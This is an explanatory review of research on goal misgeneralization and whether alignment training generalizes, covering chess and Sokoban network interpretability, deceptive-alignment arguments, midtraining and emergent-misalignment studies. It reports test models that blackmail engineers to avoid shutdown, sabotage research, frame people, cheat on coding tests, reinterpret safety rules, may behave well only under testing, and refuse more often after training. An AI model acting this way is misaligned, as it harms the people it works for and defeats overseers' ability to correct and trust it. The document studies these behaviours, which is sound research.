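Choosing one of four directions takes two bits. Recognizing walls and monsters, and timing jumps, takes far more, but an agent needs these abilities whether it is heading for the coin or the end of the level. Two agents could therefore share almost everything in their weights and still pursue different goals.

We can infer little about a network's goal from how much of the network is stored content. A network that consists mostly of stored facts could use them all to pursue one general goal, and one that consists mostly of general procedures could pursue a goal as arbitrary as an entry in a table. Description length measures the whole network, so whether the goal is general or arbitrary would barely affect it.

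Some goals take more bits to specify. "Go to the coin" is a short description only for a network that can already recognize coins, and a goal that involves fairness needs much more background. But if the network has learned the relevant concepts for other reasons, selecting one of them as the target may take few bits.

### Look-ahead in a chess network

Some game-playing networks work out future moves. Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that normally combines a neural network with a separate search program. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network alone, which chooses a move in a single pass. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that this network solved and a weaker one did not, since these were the most likely to require looking ahead.

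In one puzzle, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn takes it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. The network handles each of the 64 squares separately, much as a language model handles tokens, so the researchers could test whether it used information about h4 when choosing the first move. They used activation patching, replacing the activity for one square with the activity from a slightly altered position. At layer 10, patching the third move's destination lowered the odds of the correct first move by an amount that would reduce its probability from 50% to 13%. Patching the most important of the other squares, excluding the first move's destination and the altered square, would on average have reduced it only to 37%.

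One attention head often carried information from the third move's square back to the first move's square. Setting that single connection to zero had a large effect in more than a tenth of the puzzles, equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower. Removing the head's other 4,095 connections together had a much smaller effect. A simple classifier could also identify the best third move from the network's activity with 92% accuracy.

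Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that it can process positions up to seven moves ahead and along several lines of play, but that this look-ahead depends strongly on the position.

Even when the network looks ahead successfully, it may not play the move it finds. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) decoded the network's choice of move after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the choice was correct at an intermediate layer but wrong in the final output. The network still showed signs of look-ahead in these puzzles, though the effects were somewhat smaller. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87% of them, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

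Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a preference for safe play, which is sensible in most games. To test this, they shifted the activity at layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had previously got wrong in this way. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 it had previously missed and miss 129 it had previously solved. They could not identify exactly how the network implements the preference, and they measured safety with formulas from another chess engine, which may not match the network's own concepts.

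The network learns to match the moves favoured by the search program, which gave the correct move 93.1% of its weight on average on these puzzles, so the training objective did not cause the errors. Such positions had probably never come up in training. A network can therefore contain a working look-ahead procedure and still act on a heuristic, much as stored labels overrode a more general method in Merullo and colleagues' image classifier.

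### Plans in Sokoban networks

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto target squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards, without a built-in model of what each move does. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

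For each square of the board, researchers trained a classifier with only 160 parameters to predict from the network's activity whether a box would later leave that square, and in which direction. It did far better than a classifier given the board itself. Drawn as arrows, the predicted directions joined into paths that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one example, the network started with a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one. Changing the network's internal representation of these directions could also steer its behaviour.

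In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced much of this process in the weights of a similar network. The network's memory consists of 96 grids, called channels, that match the layout of the board. Many of them stand for a direction. For example, high activity at a square in a "right" channel means that a box there will go right. The researchers classed 59 channels as holding the plan. Erasing what these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the difference was not just due to the number of channels erased.

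Changing the activity in the box channels to make the agent take a specific different move worked 86.3% of the time. Changing the channels for the agent's own path worked 53.2% of the time, because they matter only when the agent is not pushing a box.

The network builds a plan in small steps. Some weights start a path next to a box or a target. Others extend it by one square, usually straight on, and work the same way all over the board. Obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and removes its last few steps so another route can take over. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but when the researchers multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, it solved a 40 × 40 level. This was only one level, and the network needed the change in weights to solve it, but a table of stored routes could not have been extended to a larger board this way.

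This mechanism also illustrates that the goal can be a small part of the network. The weights that start a path respond to the appearance of the target squares. If they responded to another object instead, the rest of the network could presumably plan a route to it just as well.

### Harmful behaviour without internal search

Much of the discussion about dangerous goals concerns mesa-optimizers, trained networks that themselves search for actions that score well on some objective. Abram Demski argues in *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* (2021) that safety researchers can leave open whether a network contains such a search, because a system that behaves well in training and harmfully afterwards has made a generalization error either way. A strong enough guarantee against errors on new inputs would therefore also rule out the harmful behaviour.

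Demski suggests weighting errors by their importance, because an average error rate would not show whether a system is safe. A system that errs once in a million decisions is safe if the errors fall at random on trivial decisions, but not if they fall on the few that matter most. He leaves open whether skilful pursuit of an unintended goal requires a compact representation of that goal. The behaviour of CoinRun agents suggests that a tendency to move in one direction can be enough, at least for very simple goals.

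Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. When two goals recommend exactly the same behaviour in every training situation but very different behaviour elsewhere, a training method that might produce any agent that does well in training may produce one that competently pursues the wrong goal. One of their examples is a system trained on an engineer's labels to classify code as correct or incorrect. Even if every label is right, the system may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code is correct, and these differ when the code has faults too subtle for the engineer to notice.

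The proof treats an agent as a mapping from conditions to policies, so it applies to agents that use tables, heuristics or search. It shows only that the wrong goal is possible. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and the proof does not give the probability of any solution.

### Whether simplicity or speed favours search

A preference for short programs might favour search, because a few lines of code can describe a powerful search and a simple objective, whereas a list of good moves for every situation would be very long. Paul Christiano has argued that this is dangerous, since most simple objectives differ from the intended one and a system pursuing a different objective may still behave well during training if that helps it later.

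One proposed remedy is to prefer fast programs, because checking whether it is still in training takes a program extra time. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), Evan Hubinger argues that this may fail. He measures speed by the number of gates in a Boolean circuit. Suppose the way to handle some large family of tasks with the fewest gates is to learn a policy for each task and then run it, and suppose that on one of these tasks the learning step finds a harmful policy. Combining the whole family into a single task gives a task whose smallest circuit contains that learning step and sometimes behaves harmfully. Choosing the learning method that uses the fewest gates does not guarantee that the policies it finds also use the fewest.

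A commenter objected that the fastest program would not need to learn anything, because it could have the right policy written in from the start, just as a programmer can replace a calculation with its result. People use machine learning to recognize images because nobody knows how to write the direct program, not because learning is the fastest way. In a predictable environment, a table would need to store only the best sequence of moves, not a response to every possible situation.

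Hubinger answers that tables grow with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm stays the same size. For example, if the task is to find the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, he would be surprised if a table could beat a method that follows the slope downhill. The commenter agrees that a table would lose when there are very many inputs, but still expects the winner to be a collection of good heuristics. Another commenter points out that the proof doesn't use the assumption about search. It needs only a harmful result on one task in the family, so the argument depends on how plausible that result is.

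Demski agrees that selecting for small Boolean circuits does not favour lookup tables, since a table's size grows exponentially with the length of the input. He expects the smallest circuits to use sophisticated algorithms wherever these exist.

He also considers Levin complexity, which combines both preferences:

`length of the program in bits + log₂(running time)`

Doubling the running time adds the same penalty as making the program one bit longer. Storing a 20-bit result therefore reduces the total penalty only if computing it would make the program more than about a million times slower. A heavier penalty on time would favour more precomputed results, but Demski doubts that any such penalty can exclude dangerous systems. People produce each new thought with a limited amount of processing, so it is hard to set a limit strict enough to rule out humanlike intelligence. A system that has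 to run for years could also spread a harmful calculation over that time.

None of these arguments describes which solutions training actually tends to produce. In the grokking experiments, the outcome depended on weight norms and on how quickly each solution formed, and neither of these corresponds to a program's length or running speed.

### What earlier training leaves behind

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) measured which goals training produces. They trained agents to find an object in 8 × 8 mazes. The object had one of three colours and one of four shapes, giving 12 possible goals. They trained 12 agents on a single goal each, then trained copies of these agents on a second goal, which produced another 96 agents, for a total of 108.

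Each test maze contained two objects, some with colours or shapes that no agent had trained on. Each agent played 100 mazes with each of the 276 possible pairs. Nothing in training had required the agents to choose between two objects, so they might have wandered about or chosen inconsistently, such as by preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

A single score for each object described most of an agent's choices. These were Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players, and a lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. That figure is an average over nearly 300 agents, including additional agents trained with a distracting object in the maze.

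Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. Agents often kept their early goals after training on new ones. For example, an agent trained on blue diamonds and then on crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.

If the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and taught the agent less about the new one. Brown and Young explain this with a model they call latent policy gradients. It represents an agent's preferences by ten numbers and simulates how training changes them. In a simplified version, an object's value is the sum of a value for its colour and a value for its shape. Each training stage raises the goal object's value to about 1.4, dividing the increase equally between its two features:

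| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.05 | 0.35 | 0.7 |

After training on red diamonds, the agent already gives a red cross half the required value for its color. The second stage has to add only the remaining 0.7, and half of that goes to the cross shape. The diamond's value stays the same because nothing in the second stage lowers it.

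The full model also lets some features gain value faster than others and lets training on one feature affect another. It uses the same 57 parameters for every agent and predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of clear cases. A version that considered only the last training stage was right in 77.3%, so earlier training matters. A version that ignored the order of the stages reached 87.1%, so order matters much less overall.

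Each agent had 4.8 million parameters, so ten numbers are a very short summary of its preferences. This fits the idea that a goal can take few bits, but Brown and Young did not look inside the networks, so it doesn't show that the networks store preferences this compactly. Consistent choices also don't show that an agent plans.

### Training on the levels where an agent does worst

Standard training maximizes the average reward over a fixed mix of levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can leave an agent with the wrong goal. Suppose the intended goal and a substitute goal require different behaviour in only 1% of training levels. An agent that pursues the substitute and fails completely on those levels loses at most 1% of the possible reward. Training that stops within 1% of the best possible result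 may therefore produce that agent.

Their alternative is based on regret:

`regret on a level = best possible reward − reward the agent obtains`

A second program, the adversary, looks for levels where the agent's regret is high, and the agent trains on those. This is called minimax regret because the agent tries to minimize the largest regret the adversary can find. If the agent ignores cheese that is away from the corner, the adversary will keep supplying mazes with cheese away from the corner. The researchers prove that if an agent is within a small margin of the best possible result on this objective, its reward on any mix of the available levels is within the same margin of the best possible reward.

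They tested the idea in three grid games, varying the share of levels that distinguish the two goals from 0.001% to 10%. With standard training, agents pursued the wrong goal in two of the games until the share reached about 10%. In the third, where cheese usually lay on a dish, a share of 1% was enough for agents to learn the right goal. In the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method succeeded at 1%. The best method, which edited existing levels to make similar ones and used the exact regret, succeeded in all three games even at 0.001%.

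When the adversary cannot compute regret exactly, it has to estimate the best possible reward on a level from the highest reward the agent has ever achieved there. This worked badly in the game with keys and chests, where the agent rarely did well on the important levels by chance. The estimates therefore missed much of the agent's regret, and the method that edited levels did worse than standard training. The regret-based methods also failed when no training level distinguished the goals, unless their edits could create such levels. The approach assumes that the reward is correct on the rare levels that distinguish the goals, which a designer may not have thought about.

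### What toy mazes cannot show

In a maze, researchers can list the plausible goals in advance and design a test to tell them apart. Even in CoinRun, they had to alter the wall to distinguish two versions of "go right". A system that works with people and computers could have far more possible goals, and many may not divide neatly into features such as colour and shape. Brown and Young also used only one type of network, one training algorithm and one run for each training history.

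These agents received only the game as input and had no information about how they were trained. The experiments therefore provide no evidence about the danger in Christiano's argument, that a system might behave well because it recognizes that it is in training.

The regret results also depend on knowing the best possible performance. In a small game such as a maze, a short program can find the best route, which gives the adversary an exact standard for judging the agent. For most open-ended work, nobody can calculate the best possible result.

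## Whether alignment training teaches responses or principles

A developer can demonstrate good behaviour to a language model in only a small fraction of the situations it will meet. From those examples the model may learn responses that suit similar situations, or it may learn a principle that also applies elsewhere. Good behaviour in training does not show which it learned, just as an agent that ran to the right in CoinRun could have been seeking the coin or could have learned only to run right. Researchers therefore test models on situations that differ in kind from the training examples, and vary the training data to see what carries over.

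### Actions and reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments of this kind at Anthropic. Earlier tests had placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. Kutasov and colleagues used three such scenarios, in which the model could commit blackmail, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful action 22% of the time on average.

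The researchers first generated about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios and kept only those in which the assistant did nothing harmful. Fine-tuning the model (training it further) on these transcripts lowered the rate only to 15%. They then generated new responses with extra instructions, such as telling the model to acknowledge uncertainty and leave final decisions to people, and deleted the instructions before training. These responses more often weighed the ethics of the situation instead of just ignoring the harmful option. Training on them lowered the rate to about 3%.

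The assistant behaved correctly in both datasets, so its actions cannot explain the difference. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the difference to the assistant's reasons. That is plausible, but the instructions also asked for transparency and deference to people, so the responses may have differed in other ways.

In another dataset, users ask for advice about their own dilemmas. For example, a security architect for a power grid asks how much of the network its automated defences should be allowed to disrupt without human approval. None of these scenarios resemble the tests, and the model only gives advice, so the data contain no action that it could copy in the tests.

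| Training data | Size in tokens | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | | 22% |
| Correct behaviour in test-like scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios with ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

Three million tokens of advice thus worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. The result depended on both the subject of the advice and the last step of preparing it, in which Claude rewrote each answer to follow its constitution more closely. The constitution is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and behave. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

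The model trained on advice also did best on a broader automated assessment of misbehaviour. Anthropic had instead trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on test-like scenarios. That model almost never committed blackmail, but it misbehaved far more often than later models in situations unlike its training. A test that resembles the training data can overstate what a model has learned, just as held-out sums can when they are surrounded by training sums.

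In versions of the research-sabotage test, Claude Sonnet 4 was much more likely to do harm when the scenario gave the AI system a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model in those cases relied on expectations about AI systems from its original training text, including science fiction.

### Reciting a constitution

Anthropic also trained models on invented documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts, and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Training on a large set of these cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

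Kutasov and colleagues worried that a model might learn to recite the constitution without acting on it. To check, they compared experimental models trained on different sets of documents. Each model answered factual questions about the constitution and open-ended questions about its values, and went through the blackmail scenario. Models that remembered more of the constitution also tended to answer the open-ended questions better and blackmail less often. The drop in blackmail suggests that the documents taught more than recitation. But larger sets of documents could have improved memory and behaviour separately, so the correlation does not show that the models acted on what they remembered.

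The models also answered differently when asked "what do you think" than when asked "what does Claude think". The difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. It suggests that the models had partly learned facts about a character called Claude without fully applying them to themselves.

Google DeepMind's *synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes a similar problem with Gemini 3 Flash. Early versions trained on documents about Gemini's good traits got better at naming those traits but did not reliably show them in conversation.

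### Examples that fit two motives

Midtraining is a stage between a model's first training on general text and its fine-tuning on conversations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) used it to control what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They midtrained two copies of a small Llama model on documents explaining a preference for certain cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy's documents explained the preference as a liking for affordable things, and the other's as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies identically to prefer those cheeses. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in fields such as art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on political questions.

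The researchers also tested models acting as a company's email agent that discovers it may be replaced. Midtraining on documents about self-preservation, followed by fine-tuning on simple conversations, lowered the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Neither stage alone lowered the rate nearly as much.

They then compared three specifications that shared the same five rules. One contained only the rules, one added the reasons behind them, and one added many subrules. Both additions improved behaviour in the email tests. With only the five rules, one model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify harmful actions 20% of the time. Subrules lowered this to 12% and reasons to 2%. Reasons helped more, but more detailed rules also carried over to new situations.

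Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, found that the effects of midtraining are easy to reverse. Their models chose between the cheapest crew for a trading voyage and the one that satisfied a charter of seven rules. One model trained on 190 million tokens of documents about following the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which profit and the charter led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. Changing 164 of the examples to favour profit lowered this to 13%. In conversation, the altered model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

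The other 8,028 examples fit both motives equally well, so the 164 were the only fine-tuning examples that indicated which one to follow. As in CoinRun, a small share of informative examples had a large effect. Such examples can correct a wrong motive or replace the intended one.

Rules also carried over poorly if the fine-tuning examples never tested them. In another experiment, all the examples favoured the charter but tested only five of its seven rules. A model trained on documents about all seven followed the two untested rules 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model trained without those documents. In a smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced the documents' demonstrations of the two rules with general descriptions.

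Reinforcement learning weakened the effect further. When models learned the ambiguous task this way without writing out their reasoning, the charter documents made a difference of only 8 percentage points. A model that did write out its reasoning sometimes quoted the charter word for word and then chose the cheapest crew anyway, which is the failure Kutasov and colleagues had worried about.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a mostly negative result. OpenAI trained one copy of a model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents in which AI systems behave well, and another on the same number in which they behave badly. The documents came from *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which had found that positive documents about AI improve alignment scores. After further training in reasoning, the first copy still did better on multiple-choice questions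 close to the documents. The two copies did about equally well on most chat tests, and on agent tasks neither differed significantly on average from a model that had not been trained on the documents.

Differences in method may explain why Anthropic's results were better. OpenAI used only invented scenarios about AI systems and followed them with training in mathematics and coding, but no safety training. Li, Wichers and colleagues combined their documents with matching demonstrations. But demonstrations cannot fully explain the difference, because Anthropic's documents about the constitution reduced blackmail even when the training that followed consisted mostly of generic conversations.

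### Rewarding good traits

In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's reinforcement learning data with difficult conversations on subjects such as health, law and engineering. In these conversations, they directly rewarded 15 traits, including truthfulness and openness to correction. They also trained a comparison model on ordinary data alone, using the same computing power.

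The model trained on good traits scored higher on 44 of 53 independently built tests, and its average gain across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and the model did significantly worse on three.

In a stricter experiment, all the special conversations were about health. The resulting model still did better than the comparison model on 17 of 19 tests. For example, on coding tasks that could be passed only by cheating, its score for avoiding cheating rose from 13.6% to 40.0%. Conversations about health contain no answers to coding problems, so the model must have learned something that applies to both.

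Jagadeesh and colleagues found significant improvement on seven of the ten tests they checked with the original rewards, but on none when they used the same multi-subject conversations and rewarded only general helpfulness and following instructions. Exposure to the conversations was therefore not enough to produce the improvement.

The trained model still did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only requests that neither model refused. This suggests that greater caution doesn't fully explain the improvement, although the model did refuse more often after training. Its refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% in the alignment tests and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday requests.

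The model might also have learned to recognize tests and behave well only in them. Sixteen of the 53 tests used data from real users, which makes them harder to recognize as tests. The trained model did better on 14 of these, but by only 3.6 points on average. Some of the improvement therefore seems to apply in ordinary use, but recognizing tests may have contributed to the rest.

### Deep values and surface preferences

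Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who explain the treatment options, and all of these doctors happen to specialize in family medicine. An assistant could conclude that the patient values explanations or prefers family doctors. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tests which conclusion a model draws in cases like this.

Each prompt contained up to 40 choices by one user, who always preferred the option that combined a particular moral value with a particular surface feature. For example, the user might prefer avoiding harm in formal language to justice in informal language. The last question swapped the features, so the model had to predict whether the user would choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language. The researchers recorded how often the model predicted the option that matched the value in the user's earlier choices.

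Nine models averaged 30%, compared with the 50% that guessing would give, so they usually followed the surface feature. Giving them 40 examples instead of five made no real difference. Asking them to reason step by step lowered the figure to 25%, and telling them to go by the deeper value raised it only to 33%.

The models, which date from 2024 and early 2025, learned about the user only from the prompt, with no change to their weights. The benchmark therefore measures how they interpret someone else's choices, which may not reflect the values they learn in training. Ashkinaze and colleagues also accept that the surface feature can sometimes be the more reasonable guess. In their main check with human participants, 91% of predictions followed the value, but the participants already knew which value the user preferred. The check shows that the options expressed the intended values, but not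 how often people would infer those values from the examples.

### Emergent misalignment

Harmful behaviour can also spread from one subject to others. Jan Betley and colleagues found that a model fine-tuned to write insecure code may start giving harmful answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed before seeing the results did not predict it.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why a model learns broad misbehaviour from data that require only a narrow kind. In an earlier version of the work, they fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions, and also misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions.

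Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not confine the misalignment to medicine. When the mixture contained enough good advice to remove the general misalignment, the model also gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. The researchers succeeded by penalizing any change in the model's output probabilities on other subjects. The resulting model gave bad advice on up to 65% of medical questions and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

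To compare the efficiency of the two solutions, they scaled the weight changes from fine-tuning up and down and recorded the error on the bad medical advice at each size. The broad solution reached a lower error, usually with smaller changes. This is close to the idea of circuit efficiency that Varma and colleagues used to explain grokking.

To measure stability, they mixed the changes x with random noise y at right angles to them:

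`x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + ε y`

The narrow solution's error rose faster as the share of noise ε increased. When the researchers took models that had learned the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training, the models became broadly misaligned again.

Surprisingly, the broad solution is also better at predicting bad medical advice. One possible reason is that the narrow solution depends on a condition, "if the question is medical", and a single mistake about the condition adds a large loss. Suppose the broad model gives every harmful answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of one bit. The narrow model gives it 60% when it recognizes the question as medical and 1% when it does not. If it fails to recognize one medical question in 20, its average loss is 1.03 bits, slightly worse than the broad model's. It is doubtful that this happens in practice, since language models are very good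 at recognizing medical questions.

A weaker penalty sometimes produced models that gave no misaligned answers to the general questions but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the weight changes. These models had already learned the broad solution, but too weakly for the tests to detect.

### What the critics found

In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made it broadly misaligned. About 40 examples of safe advice seemed to reverse this, and the model then stayed aligned even when they trained it on risky advice again. But the safe answers in the dataset were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the two kinds of answer similar in length, retraining on risky advice misaligned the model again.

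The difference in length therefore explains much of the apparent cure, but not emergent misalignment itself, which Rao and colleagues reproduced. Earlier work had linked the onset of misalignment to abrupt turns in the direction of weight changes, but Rao and colleagues found that these turns did not consistently accompany changes in behaviour.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalization from similar inputs. Before any harmful training, they measured how far the model's internal activity on each of 822 test prompts was from its average activity on the training prompts. After training, test prompts closer to that average drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

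That figure probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single prompt, because the researchers averaged harmfulness scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the layer with the strongest correlation. Still, the correlation was only −0.07 for the models before harmful training, so the pattern does not just come from some prompts being more likely to draw harmful answers from any model.

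Changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting bad advice as code or insecure code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

Studies disagree most sharply about what happens inside the model. Soligo and colleagues report that models trained on different harmful datasets develop the same direction of internal activity for general misalignment. Li, Dai and colleagues found similar directions for medical and financial advice, but almost no similarity between the directions for medical advice and insecure code. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own direction lowered the misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the direction found in a model trained on insecure code instead raised the rate to 15.3%, so a single direction cannot explain every case.

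The two accounts are otherwise compatible. A broad solution can be more efficient for a network to represent and still have its strongest effects near the training data. Distance from that data predicts where misbehaviour will appear, but it does not explain why a model trained only on medical advice changes its answers to other questions at all.

### Which values change together

Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, looked for a way to predict the side effects of alignment training. They trained models on one value at a time, using 49 values from Anthropic's constitution, and measured how each model's adherence to 66 values changed. If adherence to a value rises from a to a′, the score is

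`G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a)`

For example, a rise from 40% to 70% closes half of the gap to 100%, so G is 0.5. If adherence falls, G is the change divided by the starting rate, a, so a fall to zero gives −1.

The researchers then tried to predict these scores from the untrained models. Comparing written descriptions of the values was nearly useless, with a correlation of 0.05, so two values can sound unrelated to a person and still change together in a model. Comparing the text of responses that followed or opposed each value worked much better. The best method used the model's internal activity while it processed such responses and reached a correlation of 0.45. The highest possible correlation for this kind of measure was about 0.89, so much of the pattern remains unexplained.

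The internal measure also helped predict how well a model trained on several values would return to them after a challenge. Liu and colleagues trained 64 versions of a model on six values each, then inserted a statement opposing those values into each version's conversation. Versions with more similar internal representations of their six values were more likely to return to their trained behaviour (correlation 0.43).

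### General rules can be wrong

In the experiments with bad medical advice, the broadly misaligned model had learned the more general rule. The narrow model was safer because it kept a condition that limited the harm to medical questions. Transfer to new subjects counted as success in OpenAI's experiments with good traits, but it made the bad advice dangerous.

Even when every training example is reasonable, a model can learn the behaviour without the condition that makes it useful. Google DeepMind tried to teach Gemini 3 Flash to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, but the model learned a general rule of asking all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

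Most of these studies judge models by their outputs, often with another language model as the judge. Such tests can show that a change carries over to new situations, but they seldom show why. A model could do well because it applies a principle, because many separate heuristics happen to produce the same answers as that principle, or because it has become more cautious overall. The model's own explanations do not settle which of these is true, since Baines and colleagues' model could quote the charter and then act against it. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully understand why their methods work.

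Studies of models' internals have mostly found directions of activity associated with a behaviour, which do not explain how the model chooses an action. For arithmetic, researchers could change the circuit for one digit and check whether the answer changed as predicted. A comparable experiment on alignment training would alter the model's internal representation of one consideration, such as whether a person would come to harm, and test whether its decisions change accordingly across many unrelated dilemmas.
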